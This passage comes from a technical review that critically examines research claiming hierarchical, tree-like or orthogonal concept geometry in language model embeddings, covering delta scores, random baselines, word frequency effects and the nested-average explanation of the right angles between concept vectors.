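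score ≈ 4 / √(2 × participation ratio) × (t / largest distance)

In a prompt of 50 tokens, the largest distance would be 4% to 23% longer than the typical one for the clouds in this table:

| Participation ratio | Approximate score without any hierarchy |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.23 |

The published embedding scores match structureless clouds with participation ratios between 500 and 2,000. LLaMA3-8B's hidden states match clouds with ratios between about 75 and 100. A more exhaustive search for the largest delta would raise the expected scores by about a fifth. This calculation shows that scores this low can occur without a tree, but it does not show that the embeddings are structureless, because the two papers don't report participation ratios.

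The workshop paper concludes that the models partly lose the input's organisation during processing, because the last hidden states have higher scores. A fall in the participation ratio between the two layers would also raise the score. The paper also finds that fine-tuning lowers the score, for example from 0.23 to 0.18 for LLaMA3-8B on the easiest problems, and suggests that the model has learned more of the problems' hierarchy. In a structureless cloud, a rise in the participation ratio from 100 to about 180 would have the same effect on the score.

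Menglin Yang and colleagues checked their method on random graphs with known deltas. They embedded the graphs with a small neural network and found that the embeddings' delta rose with the graph's delta. This is evidence that tree-like graphs tend to produce low deltas. It doesn't show that only tree-like data produces them, because the check included no structureless vectors.

### Scores above the possible maximum

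Zhichao Yang and colleagues measured 2,748 prompts in each of ten models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. With one measurement per prompt at every layer, including the input embeddings, this gives 818,904 measurements. The median scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base were:

| Prompts | Input embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
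| HumanEval (programming) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

In the final layer, the medians for the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. The paper interprets this pattern as a change in organisation with depth, in which middle layers have to represent many relationships that don't fit a single tree, and final layers compress them into a simpler, more tree-like form for predicting the next token.

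However, the paper's formula can't produce these numbers, because undoubled relative delta is at most 0.293 for Euclidean distances. Every median in the table exceeds that limit, as do all the final-layer medians for the other models. If the code doubled delta without the paper mentioning it, the limit would be 0.586. Of the 24 final-layer medians for the larger models, 17 would fall within that limit, but none of the middle-layer medians would.

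Comparison with the other group's results also suggests a discrepancy. Without the doubling, the workshop paper's scores for the last hidden states of LLaMA3-8B are 0.12 to 0.13. The atlas lists 0.41 to 0.52 for two closely related models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts differ, but it would be surprising if that changed the score more than threefold.

The calculation behind the atlas must therefore differ from its description. The paper names no public code, so the cause remains open. One conjecture is that the code subtracts the smallest of the three sums from the largest, instead of subtracting the middle one:

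(L − S) / (2 × largest distance)

This ratio ranges from 0 to 1, and it would be close to 1 in layers with two outlier tokens. Suppose two outliers are 10 apart, as are two ordinary tokens, and each outlier is 1,000 from each ordinary token. The three sums are 20, 2,000 and 2,000. The correct delta is zero, because these distances fit a tree with one long inner branch, but the mistaken formula gives 1,980/2,000, or 0.99. Massive activations at the first token and the first full stop could create this arrangement in the middle layers.

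The conjecture would also explain the scores of the input embeddings. These models add no position information at this stage, so two occurrences of the same token have identical vectors. If a group contains two copies each of two tokens whose vectors are a distance d apart, the sums are 0, 2d and 2d. The mistaken formula then gives d divided by the largest distance, which is close to 1 if most distances are similar. The TruthfulQA questions are short and repeat few words, which fits their much lower median score. The MATH500 scores have lower and upper quartiles of 0.384 and 0.908, as one might expect if only some prompts had such groups.

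This mistake would be easy to make, and the algorithm that Chourasia and colleagues print contains a similar one. It uses the similarities from the previous section, measured from a reference point r. In a tree, the similarity of a and c is at least the smaller of the similarities of a and b and of b and c. The test should subtract the similarity of a and c from this smaller value, but the printed algorithm does the reverse. For the four leaves of the taxonomy, it gives 2 instead of 0 for some orderings of the points. In general, the largest result over all orderings of four points is (L − S)/2, which is the numerator in the conjecture. Their code may still have the right sign, because most of their standard deviations are about twice the averages. For structureless normal data, the ratio of standard deviation to average would be 1.98 if the code counts only real violations and 2.30 if it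 follows the printed algorithm.

If the conjecture about the atlas is right, the atlas's highest scores come from groups that fit a tree exactly, and its main conclusion about depth does not follow. Other errors could produce similar numbers. Running the code on two test cases would show whether it computes the published formula. The corners of a square should score 0.293, and the leaves of the taxonomy should score 0.

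The atlas includes several controls. The most detailed one compares Qwen2.5-7B-Base with a version trained for programming, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct, on 50 HumanEval prompts. In the final layer, the median score for the prompt tokens was 0.665 for the base model and 0.422 for the programming model, which scored lower on all 50 prompts. For the code the models then wrote, the medians were 0.676 and 0.423, a difference of −0.254. The difference was −0.356 with cosine distance, −0.308 with Euclidean distance after length normalisation, and −0.287 with the setting labelled "centered-L2".

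The result with length normalisation rules out vector length as the sole cause of the difference. Outlier tokens could still matter, since they can keep an unusual direction after normalisation. The "centered-L2" result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define the setting. Centring alone preserves Euclidean distances, so the change from −0.254 to −0.287 must come from a further step or from drawing different groups of tokens.

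The authors also sorted prompts by length and found that, for the base model, HumanEval and WinoGrande scored higher than MATH500 in every length quartile. They ran a separate control on a network with random weights. They describe it as initial evidence that the scores depend on what the model has learned, but give no numbers and note that it covers only one architecture and two sets of prompts.

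These controls make it likely that the two Qwen models differ in some geometric property. They don't show which one, because they all use the same unexplained score. For now, the atlas doesn't support the claims that final layers are more tree-like than middle layers or that programming models organise code more like a tree.

### Scores that follow the size of the vectors

Chourasia and colleagues studied four protein language models (SeqVec, ESM-2, TAPE and ProtT5), which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about hierarchies of word meanings, even though the paper's title refers to LLM embeddings. They used 186 proteins, half of which bind to DNA, and two sets of short proteins labelled by their activity against lung cancer cells (901 proteins) and breast cancer cells (949).

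The paper reports that ProtT5 has the most tree-like embeddings and SeqVec some of the least. It compares the models on three scores: average delta, the difference between the longest and middle sides of a triangle, and a score based on neighbour joining. None of these is divided by a typical distance, so making a model's vectors ten times as long would multiply all three scores by ten without changing the shape of the data.

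The neighbour-joining score measures nothing but this scale. To decide which two points to join first, the algorithm computes a value for each pair among n points:

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where R(i) is the sum of the distances from i to all the other points. Chourasia and colleagues average the absolute values of Q and treat a low average as a sign of a tree. But when we add up Q over all pairs, each distance enters n − 2 times with a plus sign and 2(n − 1) times with a minus sign, which leaves −n times the distance. The triangle inequality ensures that no Q is positive. Therefore

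average of |Q| = n × average distance

for any set of distances, whether or not it fits a tree. In the taxonomy, for instance, the four leaves have an average distance of 3.33 and an average |Q| of 13.33.

This identity makes it possible to recover the average distances from the published scores and use them to normalise delta. For the lung cancer data, the results are:

| Model | Average distance | Average delta | Delta / distance | Delta / distance, hyperbolic |
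|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqVec | 31.8 | 0.590 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ESM-2 | 30.5 | 1.090 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| ProtT5 | 2.5 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| TAPE | 11.9 | 0.594 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

ProtT5 has the lowest raw delta because its vectors are close together. When delta is normalised by the average distance, SeqVec fits a tree best and ProtT5 is third. The breast cancer data give the same order. For the DNA-binding data, however, ProtT5 has the lowest normalised delta, at 0.024.

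The last column uses distances in the *Poincaré ball*, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. The paper reports a different ranking for these distances, with ESM-2 as the most tree-like model on the lung and breast cancer data, and suggests that hyperbolic geometry preserves hierarchical relationships better. But the two columns almost agree once we divide delta by the average distance, so the new ranking comes from the different sizes of the distances. The near agreement would make sense if the vectors lay close to the centre of the ball, where hyperbolic distances are almost proportional to Euclidean ones.

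The synthetic comparisons don't help to interpret these scores, because delta depends on scale. The average delta was 0.32 for random points on a sphere, 0.31 for a dense graph and 0.29 for random points in a hyperbolic disc, but a score for a sphere of radius 1 can't serve as a baseline for embeddings that are 30 apart. A suitable baseline would be structureless data with the same average distance and the same variance along each principal component as the model's embeddings.

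### Word frequency and vector length

Menglin Yang and colleagues also report, without relying on delta, that frequent tokens have shorter input embeddings than rare ones. They interpret this as a hierarchy with general concepts near the origin and specific ones farther out. Their project page, *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models (HypLoRA)*, labels frequent tokens "abstract" and rare ones "specific", and the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* cites the same observation.

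The main evidence is a comparison of four groups of words. These are the averages for LLaMA3-8B, with frequencies counted in the arithmetic problems:

| Group | Frequency | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Function words, such as "to", "and", "is" | 4,937 | 0.353 |
| Question and quantity words, such as "how", "many", "cost" | 2,710 | 0.456 |
| Category nouns: "animal", "fruit", "number", "color", "size" | 293 | 0.499 |
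| Specific words, such as "dog", "apple", "purple", "380" | 97 | 0.569 |

The order was the same in all four models. But each more specific group also contains rarer words, so the order doesn't separate the effects of generality and frequency. The first two groups also have no place in a taxonomy. "To" is more frequent than "apple", but it doesn't name a category that includes apples. Only the comparison between category nouns and specific words concerns levels of generality.

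In that comparison, the difference is small in some models. In LLaMA-13B, the average length is 1.494 for the category nouns and 1.501 for the specific words. The lengths of the specific words range from 1.470 to 1.526, which is within the category nouns' range of 1.453 to 1.532. The same is true in LLaMA-7B.

We can estimate how much of the difference frequency would explain. For each model, draw a straight line through the averages for function words and category nouns, with the logarithm of frequency on one axis and vector length on the other. Extending the line to the frequency of the specific words predicts how much longer they should be than the category nouns if only frequency mattered:

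| Model | Predicted difference in length | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The vectors for the specific words are slightly longer than predicted in two models and shorter in the other two. This estimate is rough because it assumes a linear relationship and treats function words and nouns alike. Still, the published averages show no consistent effect of generality beyond that of frequency.

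A better test would use words for which the two explanations predict different vector lengths. "Dog" is more specific than "mammal" but also more common, so "mammal" would have the shorter vector if length reflected generality, and "dog" would if length reflected frequency. A study could collect many such pairs from WordNet, or compare general and specific words of equal frequency. Word frequencies from the model's training data would be better than counts from arithmetic problems, where "how" and "many" are unusually common.

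Menglin Yang and colleagues treat the low delta of the embeddings as further support for their claim about vector length. Delta can't support that claim, because adding the same offset to every embedding would change which words are closest to the origin but leave delta unchanged. Delta also doesn't depend on which word belongs to which point, so swapping "animal" and "dog" wouldn't change it.

Their theoretical argument connects hyperbolic space with the power law that token frequencies follow. The number of tokens with frequency k is proportional to k^(−γ), and they estimate γ at about 1.9. They assume that frequency falls exponentially with a token's distance r from the centre, and that the density of tokens is proportional to exp(−ζr), where ζ is positive. From this they derive γ = 1 − ζ, which is less than 1 and so can't match their estimate. If the density instead increases outwards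 as exp(ζr), then γ = 1 + ζ, and ζ = 0.9 gives the right value. But any γ above 1 can be matched by choosing ζ, so the derivation shows that a power law is compatible with a hyperbolic arrangement but doesn't show that the embeddings have one.

The paper acknowledges some of these limits, noting that a power law alone doesn't identify the structure behind it, that the relation between frequency and length is a correlation, and that the mechanism needs further study.

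### Tree-likeness and task performance

Chourasia and colleagues report that more tree-like embeddings went with better performance, judged by how well standard classifiers could predict the proteins' labels from each model's embeddings. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. If this link is reliable, it would be a reason to measure delta even without knowing what the branches represent.

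On the lung cancer data, the best classifier scored 0.87 with ESM-2, 0.83 with ProtT5, 0.83 with TAPE and 0.82 with SeqVec. ESM-2 also had the best result on the breast cancer data, yet it had the highest Euclidean delta of the four models on both data sets. The paper attributes ESM-2's success to its low delta under the hyperbolic distance, and ProtT5's good results to its low Euclidean delta. After normalisation, SeqVec is the most tree-like model on both cancer data sets under either distance, but its best classification result is the lowest of the four on both. This removes the evidence for the claimed link between tree-likeness and better classification, though four models are too few to establish the opposite link. The paper also acknowledges that SeqVec forms the clearest clusters on the DNA-binding data despite its poor scores for tree-likeness.

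In a workshop paper, Menglin Yang's group claims that harder arithmetic problems produce less tree-like hidden states. Averaged over the four models, the score rises from 0.27 for MAWPS, the easiest set of problems, to 0.30 for AQuA, the hardest. The group also had GPT-4 Turbo rate each problem's difficulty and found the same trend. But 52 of the 61 problems rated as hard come from AQuA, so the ratings hardly separate difficulty from other differences between the sets, such as wording and length.

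The fine-tuning method provides less direct evidence. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) adjusts a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. HypLoRA, the method in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning*, maps the vectors into hyperbolic space, applies the additions there, and maps the results back. It raised average accuracy on the arithmetic problems for all six models tested, from 80.8% to 88.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 51.0% to 51.5% for LLaMA-13B.

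This kind of improvement could have causes other than hierarchy. The paper shows that the hyperbolic mapping makes the adjustment depend nonlinearly on each vector's length, unlike in ordinary LoRA. The workshop paper tested an earlier version of the method against LoRA with a simple rescaling of the vectors. On AQuA, LLaMA3-8B reached 31.7% with LoRA, 32.0% with the rescaling and 34.2% with the hyperbolic method. Rescaling alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the hyperbolic method solved only about six more of the 254 problems than rescaling did. A comparison with a nonlinear adjustment that also depends on length but has no connection to trees would show whether hyperbolic geometry is responsible.

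The pattern of gains doesn't favour the hierarchy explanation either. HypLoRA did worse than LoRA on MAWPS in five of the six models, even though MAWPS has the lowest delta of the four problem sets and a method designed for tree-like data might be expected to help most there. The workshop paper reports a similar weakness on MAWPS and suggests that simpler problems may need a different curvature.

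## Testing whether concept vectors form a hierarchy

The four-point tests don't depend on which word belongs to which point. Park and colleagues instead start with WordNet's categories and predict specific right angles between the vectors for general and specific categories. They found these angles in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. However, their procedure also produces right angles for categories of random words, as long as each general category contains the words of its specific categories. Results on words left out of the estimates are better evidence that the categories are real.

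### Why the vectors should be perpendicular

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that depends on the context and affects the model's output, such as whether the next word names an animal. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king" can change to "queen" or to the French "roi" independently. A *causal inner product* is one that makes the vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular. To obtain it, Park and colleagues transform the unembedding vectors u(y) and the last hidden state h with an invertible matrix A and an origin u₀:

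g(y) = A (u(y) − u₀) and h′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ h

Ordinary inner products between the transformed vectors then serve as causal inner products, and the model's output probabilities stay the same.

Adding the concept vector ℓ(animal) to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "eagle". The addition changes the logarithm of these odds by ℓ(animal) · (g(dog) − g(eagle)), so this product has to be zero. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with ℓ(animal). By the same reasoning, so must all other words. With a suitable origin,

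ℓ(animal) · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not

where b is a positive number.

Now consider the difference ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal). Adding it shifts the odds between birds and other animals and leaves the odds among non-animals alone. Since this is a distinction within the animals, ℓ(animal) should not affect it, which gives the main prediction:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

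By similar arguments, ℓ(animal) and the difference between "plant" and "animal" are both perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Each step down a branch should also be perpendicular to the step before it.

We can rewrite the main prediction as ℓ(animal) · ℓ(bird) = |ℓ(animal)|², which means the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it.

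### Estimating a concept vector

Park and colleagues use whitening for the matrix A, with the mean and covariance of all the unembedding vectors in the vocabulary. For each category, they then take the whitened vectors of its words and compute their average m and their covariance matrix S. The concept vector is

ℓ = (d · m) d, where d = S⁻¹m / |S⁻¹m|

This is a form of *linear discriminant analysis*. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the category's words differ, so the words' projections onto d become more alike. The length of ℓ is the average projection. A category has far fewer words than Gemma-2B has dimensions (2,048), so they estimated S with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage method. They also tried the plain average m as the concept vector, but the words' projections onto it varied more.

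The tests cover more than 900 noun and verb categories. A category's word list includes the words of its subcategories, so every mammal word also counts as an animal word. If a category has several parents in WordNet, Park and colleagues pick one, and they merge any parent with its only child. The method works only for single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out that it therefore can't handle a relation such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". Park and colleagues also note that their whitening step applies only to the final layer.

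As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that each word received the vector of a random other word while the category lists stayed the same. These are the results for Gemma's nouns:

| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with separate 70% samples of words | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
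| Projection of left-out words, scaled so that theory predicts 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories | Clearly positive | Near 0 |

The right angles also appeared for Gemma's verbs and for LLaMA-3's nouns. In another control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines were far from zero. When they centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were not close to zero either.

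### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

The first version of the paper had few of these controls. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and three colleagues, expands on an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Golechha and colleagues tested the five categories of unrelated objects (about 100 in each) and the untrained output vectors mentioned in the first section. They also tested a list of emotions that ChatGPT had sorted into groups such as joy and sadness. The emotion plots showed much the same right angles.

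They explain this with two cases. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular to one another, so the predicted right angles hold for any consistent set of categories. In their example, tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", tokens d, e and f are "rubes", and token a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg.

The example needs two small corrections. Golechha and colleagues represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c and "lant" by a, but then "blegg" · ("lant" − "blegg") is 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. Using averages instead of sums gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Whitening also includes centring, so the six vectors have cosines of −0.2 instead of 0. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because centring lowers "blegg" · "lant" and "blegg" · "blegg" by the same amount, which cancels in the difference.

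Most real models, including Gemma-2B, fall under the second case because they have too many tokens for all the vectors to be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma. Golechha and colleagues therefore expect made-up categories to satisfy the predictions with an error of about this size.

Golechha and colleagues make a similar argument about a second result. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a *polytope*, a solid with one concept vector at each corner. Under an extra assumption about what the model can control, they prove that this solid must be a *simplex*, which means that no corner lies in the flat space through the others. A simplex with four corners is a tetrahedron. Golechha and colleagues respond that random vectors almost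 always form a simplex in a high-dimensional space. In 2,048 dimensions, it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ random categories before another was likely to fall inside the solid formed by the rest. Finding a simplex is therefore not evidence of meaning.

### Right angles from nested averages

The main result depends on the vectors for "animal" and "bird" being averages over overlapping sets of words, not only on word vectors being nearly perpendicular. If the two averages were themselves perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between "animal" and "bird" minus "animal" would be −0.71.

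Take four random words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent category contains all four words, and the child contains the first two:

- parent = (1, 1, 1, 1) / 4
- child = (1, 1, 0, 0) / 2
- child − parent = (1, 1, −1, −1) / 4

The inner product of the parent with child minus parent is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/16 = 0, so the two vectors are exactly perpendicular even though the words have nothing in common.

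If we replace the parent with the average of four *other* perpendicular words, the child and the new parent have an inner product of 0. The inner product of the new parent with child minus parent is then minus the parent's squared length, or −0.25. Dividing by the lengths, 0.5 and 0.87, gives a cosine of −0.58. For a child with n words and an unrelated parent with N words, the cosine is

−1 / √(1 + N/n)

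This is −0.71 if the two categories are equally large and −0.30 if the parent has ten times as many words.

Random parents therefore give cosines far from zero even when every category is meaningless. This control rules out the possibility that any two high-dimensional vectors would pass the test. It can't rule out set inclusion as the reason vectors pass, because replacing the parent also removes the inclusion.

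The example also clarifies what whitening contributes. Suppose that word vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The cosine of the parent with child minus parent then averages about 0 with or without whitening, and its standard deviation is about

1 / √(participation ratio)

whatever the sizes of the two categories. With a participation ratio of 50, individual cosines would typically miss zero by 0.14. Whitening raises the participation ratio of Gemma's vocabulary to 2,048 and reduces the typical miss to 0.022. For random words, then, nested averages put the cosines around zero, and whitening keeps them close to it.

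Park and colleagues use S⁻¹m rather than the plain average, but the example still applies. When the words are perpendicular and equally long, their average m is perpendicular to every word's deviation from m, so the words do not vary along m. Shrinkage adds the same amount of variance in every direction, so S⁻¹m points the same way as m, and the formula for ℓ returns exactly m. Without shrinkage, S would have no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, would map m to zero.

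The vectors for real words are not perpendicular, so the two estimates differ for them. Park and colleagues applied their full method to the shuffled vectors, and the cosines were near zero when they used all the words, so the effect also occurs outside the idealised case. In an appendix, they derive the same result for averages of random vectors and give set inclusion as a possible explanation.

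### The reply and the split samples

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied online that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and that a second version of the paper had added them. He also disputed the example of joy and sadness, saying that the plot showed the plane of "sadness" and "emotion" and used no estimated vector for "joy". Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", and 0.68 between "sadness" and the difference of the two. The second number is close to the 0.71 that two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give, and far from the 0 that the theory predicts for a parent and child.

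Words for joy and sadness fit many of the same sentences, so their unembedding vectors have something in common. Golechha and colleagues had expected the vectors for opposite concepts to point in opposite directions, and they worry that steering a model both ways would otherwise be impossible. But we can steer from one concept to the other by adding the difference between their vectors, even if the vectors don't point in opposite directions.

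Park and his colleagues addressed the set-inclusion problem mainly by drawing 70% of each category's words independently, so the sample for "animal" no longer contained every word in the sample for "bird". The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, but those for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2.

The nested-average calculation predicts the second number well. If word vectors are random and perpendicular, incomplete overlap reduces the expected inner product of parent and child to 70% of the parent's squared length. The cosine should then be about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

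The real vectors don't show this drop because the words in a category have something in common. The samples for "animal" and "bird" may contain different words, but if all animal words share a component, both averages will include it. Set inclusion alone can't explain this result, which counts against the claim that the findings are "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still included that claim in its abstract when a conference blog track published it in April 2025.

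However, the split test checks the parent category much more than the child. Suppose "animal" has 100 words, a shared component accounts for a fifth of each word's squared length, and the rest of each vector is random. If a subcategory is formed by choosing 50 of the animal words at random, the expected cosine with 70% samples is about −0.06, close to the zero that Park and colleagues read as hierarchy. Grouping animals by whether their names have an even or odd number of letters could pass too. To test the child category, researchers could compare real subcategories with random subsets of the same parent.

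### Words left out of the estimate

A category's concept vector should generalize to words in the category that weren't used to estimate it. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They divided the projections by the vector's squared length, so the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The left-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the left-out words also scored close to 0.

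It is essential to test the concept vector on words that were left out when estimating it. If the vector is the plain average of a set of words, the scaled projections of those words average exactly 1, whatever the words are. For 100 random words in Gemma's whitened space, the projections would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and words outside the set would average 0 with the same spread, so a plot would show two well-separated groups. This probably explains the tidy plots that Golechha and colleagues obtained from nonsense categories of about this size. Park and colleagues' plots of animals and their polytopes also use vectors estimated from all the words.

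Related word forms could still inflate scores on the left-out test. The word lists include plurals, so "dogs" may be left out while "dog" is in the sample. The control can't reveal the effect of such pairs because shuffling breaks them up. If every word had two forms with identical vectors and different words were perpendicular, left-out words in a nonsense category would score about 0.41. With four forms, they would score 0.68. Related forms therefore can't account for scores close to 1, but splitting the lists by word instead of by token would remove the problem.

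The choice of random words also affects the comparison. If they come from the whole vocabulary, they include fragments of words, punctuation and other languages. English nouns may differ from these in ways that have nothing to do with animals. A more demanding comparison would project left-out mammal words onto the vector for "bird". The theory predicts a projection of 0, even though mammals and birds are both animals.

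Comparing sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, helps test this prediction. Mammals and birds have separate word lists, so set inclusion can't make their concept vectors similar, and in the shuffled data the vectors of siblings were nearly perpendicular. In the real data, cosines were higher for categories that are close together in WordNet. A quality that all English nouns share could not produce this pattern, because it would also raise the cosines of distant categories. The sibling comparison is therefore some of the better evidence for the taxonomy, although Park and colleagues present it as a heat map without a summary statistic.

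But the result also conflicts with the exact theory. If the vector for "mammal" is close to the average of the mammal words, a positive cosine between "mammal" and "bird" means that mammal words have a positive average projection onto "bird", but the theory predicts zero. The categories seem to share content by degrees rather than all or nothing. Nava and Wyart, who trace the geometry to word co-occurrence, likewise conclude that the geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

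### Interventions that use the same words

Park and colleagues also tested whether adding a concept vector has the predicted effect on the output. They took the difference between two parent concepts, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the hidden state. They then measured the change in the log odds between words of the two parents, and between words of two child categories that both belong to the second parent:

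| Parents | Change between parents | Children | Change between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The parent odds change a lot and the child odds change little on average, as the theory predicts. But these concept vectors come from all the words in each category, including the ones whose odds the test measures. The change is just the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors, so it doesn't depend on the text the model is reading. The test also doesn't require the model to generate text.

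We can work out what random words would give. With plain averages over two separate groups of N₀ and N₁ random words in Gemma's whitened space, the expected change between the groups is

√(2,048 × (1/N₀ + 1/N₁))

and the standard deviation across pairs of words is about 1.4. For two groups of 150 words, the change is 5.2. Two subsets of the second group would show an average change of 0, with the same standard deviation. These numbers are very close to the first row of the table, although the groups have no meaning.

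Random groups would have to contain only about 42 and 20 words to produce the larger changes in the other rows. If the real categories are larger than that, similarity between their words must contribute to the effect. Repeating the test on left-out words would settle this, because random groups would then give an average change of zero between the parents too.

A successful repeat would confirm the geometry of the output vectors, but it would not show how the model uses the concepts when it writes. To find that out, researchers would have to steer the model while it generates text, as described in the first section.

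### Regions instead of vectors

The more recent *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) also looks for a hierarchy in the unembedding layer, but without whitening. It represents each token by the region containing all the last hidden states for which the model ranks that token first. A category such as "pet" is the union of the regions for tokens such as "dog" and "cat".

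Some models add a constant β(y), called a bias, to each token's score. A little algebra shows that the token with the highest score is the one with the smallest value of

|h − c(y)|² − w(y), where c(y) = u(y)/2 and w(y) = β(y) + |u(y)|²/4

This divides the space into a *Laguerre–Voronoi diagram*, in which every token has a centre c and a weight w. If all the weights were equal, each hidden state would belong to the token with the nearest centre. A larger weight enlarges a token's region.

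Ma and Wolfinger first checked whether a linear probe could separate animal words from plant words. With Park and colleagues' whitened vectors, its error rate was 12.1% for Phi-2 and 8.7% for Gemma-2-2B. For the abstract categories of events and cognition, the error rates were 21.3% and 21.8%. When they mixed the two categories at random, the error rate rose to about 50%. A probe with so many dimensions could easily memorise the mixed labels, so this rate implies that the probe was tested on words it had not seen. The result supports the evidence from left-out words, though only for a single division into two categories.

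Their own representation had lower error rates in three of these four comparisons, which they attribute to the weights. But the quantity they add for each token is |c|² − w, which equals −β. Gemma-2-2B has no biases, so this quantity is zero for all its tokens and can't be the reason for any difference in that model's results.

To find which concepts are more general, they define a *domination score* of token j over token k:

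w(j) − w(k) − |c(j) − c(k)|²

The score is the amount by which j outscores k when the hidden state is at k's centre. They state that a positive score means that k's region lies inside j's, but this can't be true if k's region contains any points, because each hidden state belongs to only one region (apart from ties). A general word such as "animal" might outscore "dog" at the centre for "dog", but the region for "dog" could still contain hidden states elsewhere.

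Ma and Wolfinger compared the relations they found with WordNet and with a random baseline:

| Model | Domain | Accuracy | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animal | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Phi-2 | Plant | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Phi-2 | Event | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Phi-2 | Cognition | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-70M | Animal | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-70M | Plant | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-70M | Event | 0.56 | 0.54 |
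| Pythia-70M | Cognition | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The score works well for animals and plants, but in Pythia-70M it is barely better than chance for events and worse for cognition. Some of the samples may be small, because the unrounded accuracies for plants match 38 correct answers out of 43 and 37 out of 41.

Ma and Wolfinger cite the objection that nobody had compared Park and colleagues' structures with random data. That was a fair criticism of the first version but not of the published one. Their own random baseline leaves out another explanation. Multiplied out, the domination score is

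β(j) − β(k) + ½ u(k) · (u(j) − u(k))

Without biases, it has the same form as the product that Park and colleagues expect to be zero, but with raw vectors for single words. It can be positive only if u(j) is longer than u(k). With biases, it also favours tokens that the model scores higher in every context. As with the input embeddings in the previous section, both length and bias may simply reflect word frequency. A baseline that picks the more frequent word of each pair, or the one with the longer vector, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the hierarchy.

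## Testing whether principal components follow a taxonomy

The order of the principal components can also reflect a taxonomy. Nava and Wyart start from word counts instead of a theory of concepts. They prove that if words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text, the leading components of the word vectors separate the broadest branches first, then finer ones. They find this order in vectors built from word counts and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The result holds with and without whitening, and it is stronger than in comparisons that preserve the anisotropy. This makes it the clearest case so far of a hierarchy that isn't a by-product of anisotropy or its correction, although it doesn't show that the model uses the hierarchy.

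### From word counts to vectors

The theory concerns word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Let P(i, j) be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) the overall share of word i. If words were scattered at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The following statistic measures the departure from chance:

M(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

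It is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, close to 2 for pairs that occur together far more often than that, and −2 for pairs that never occur together.

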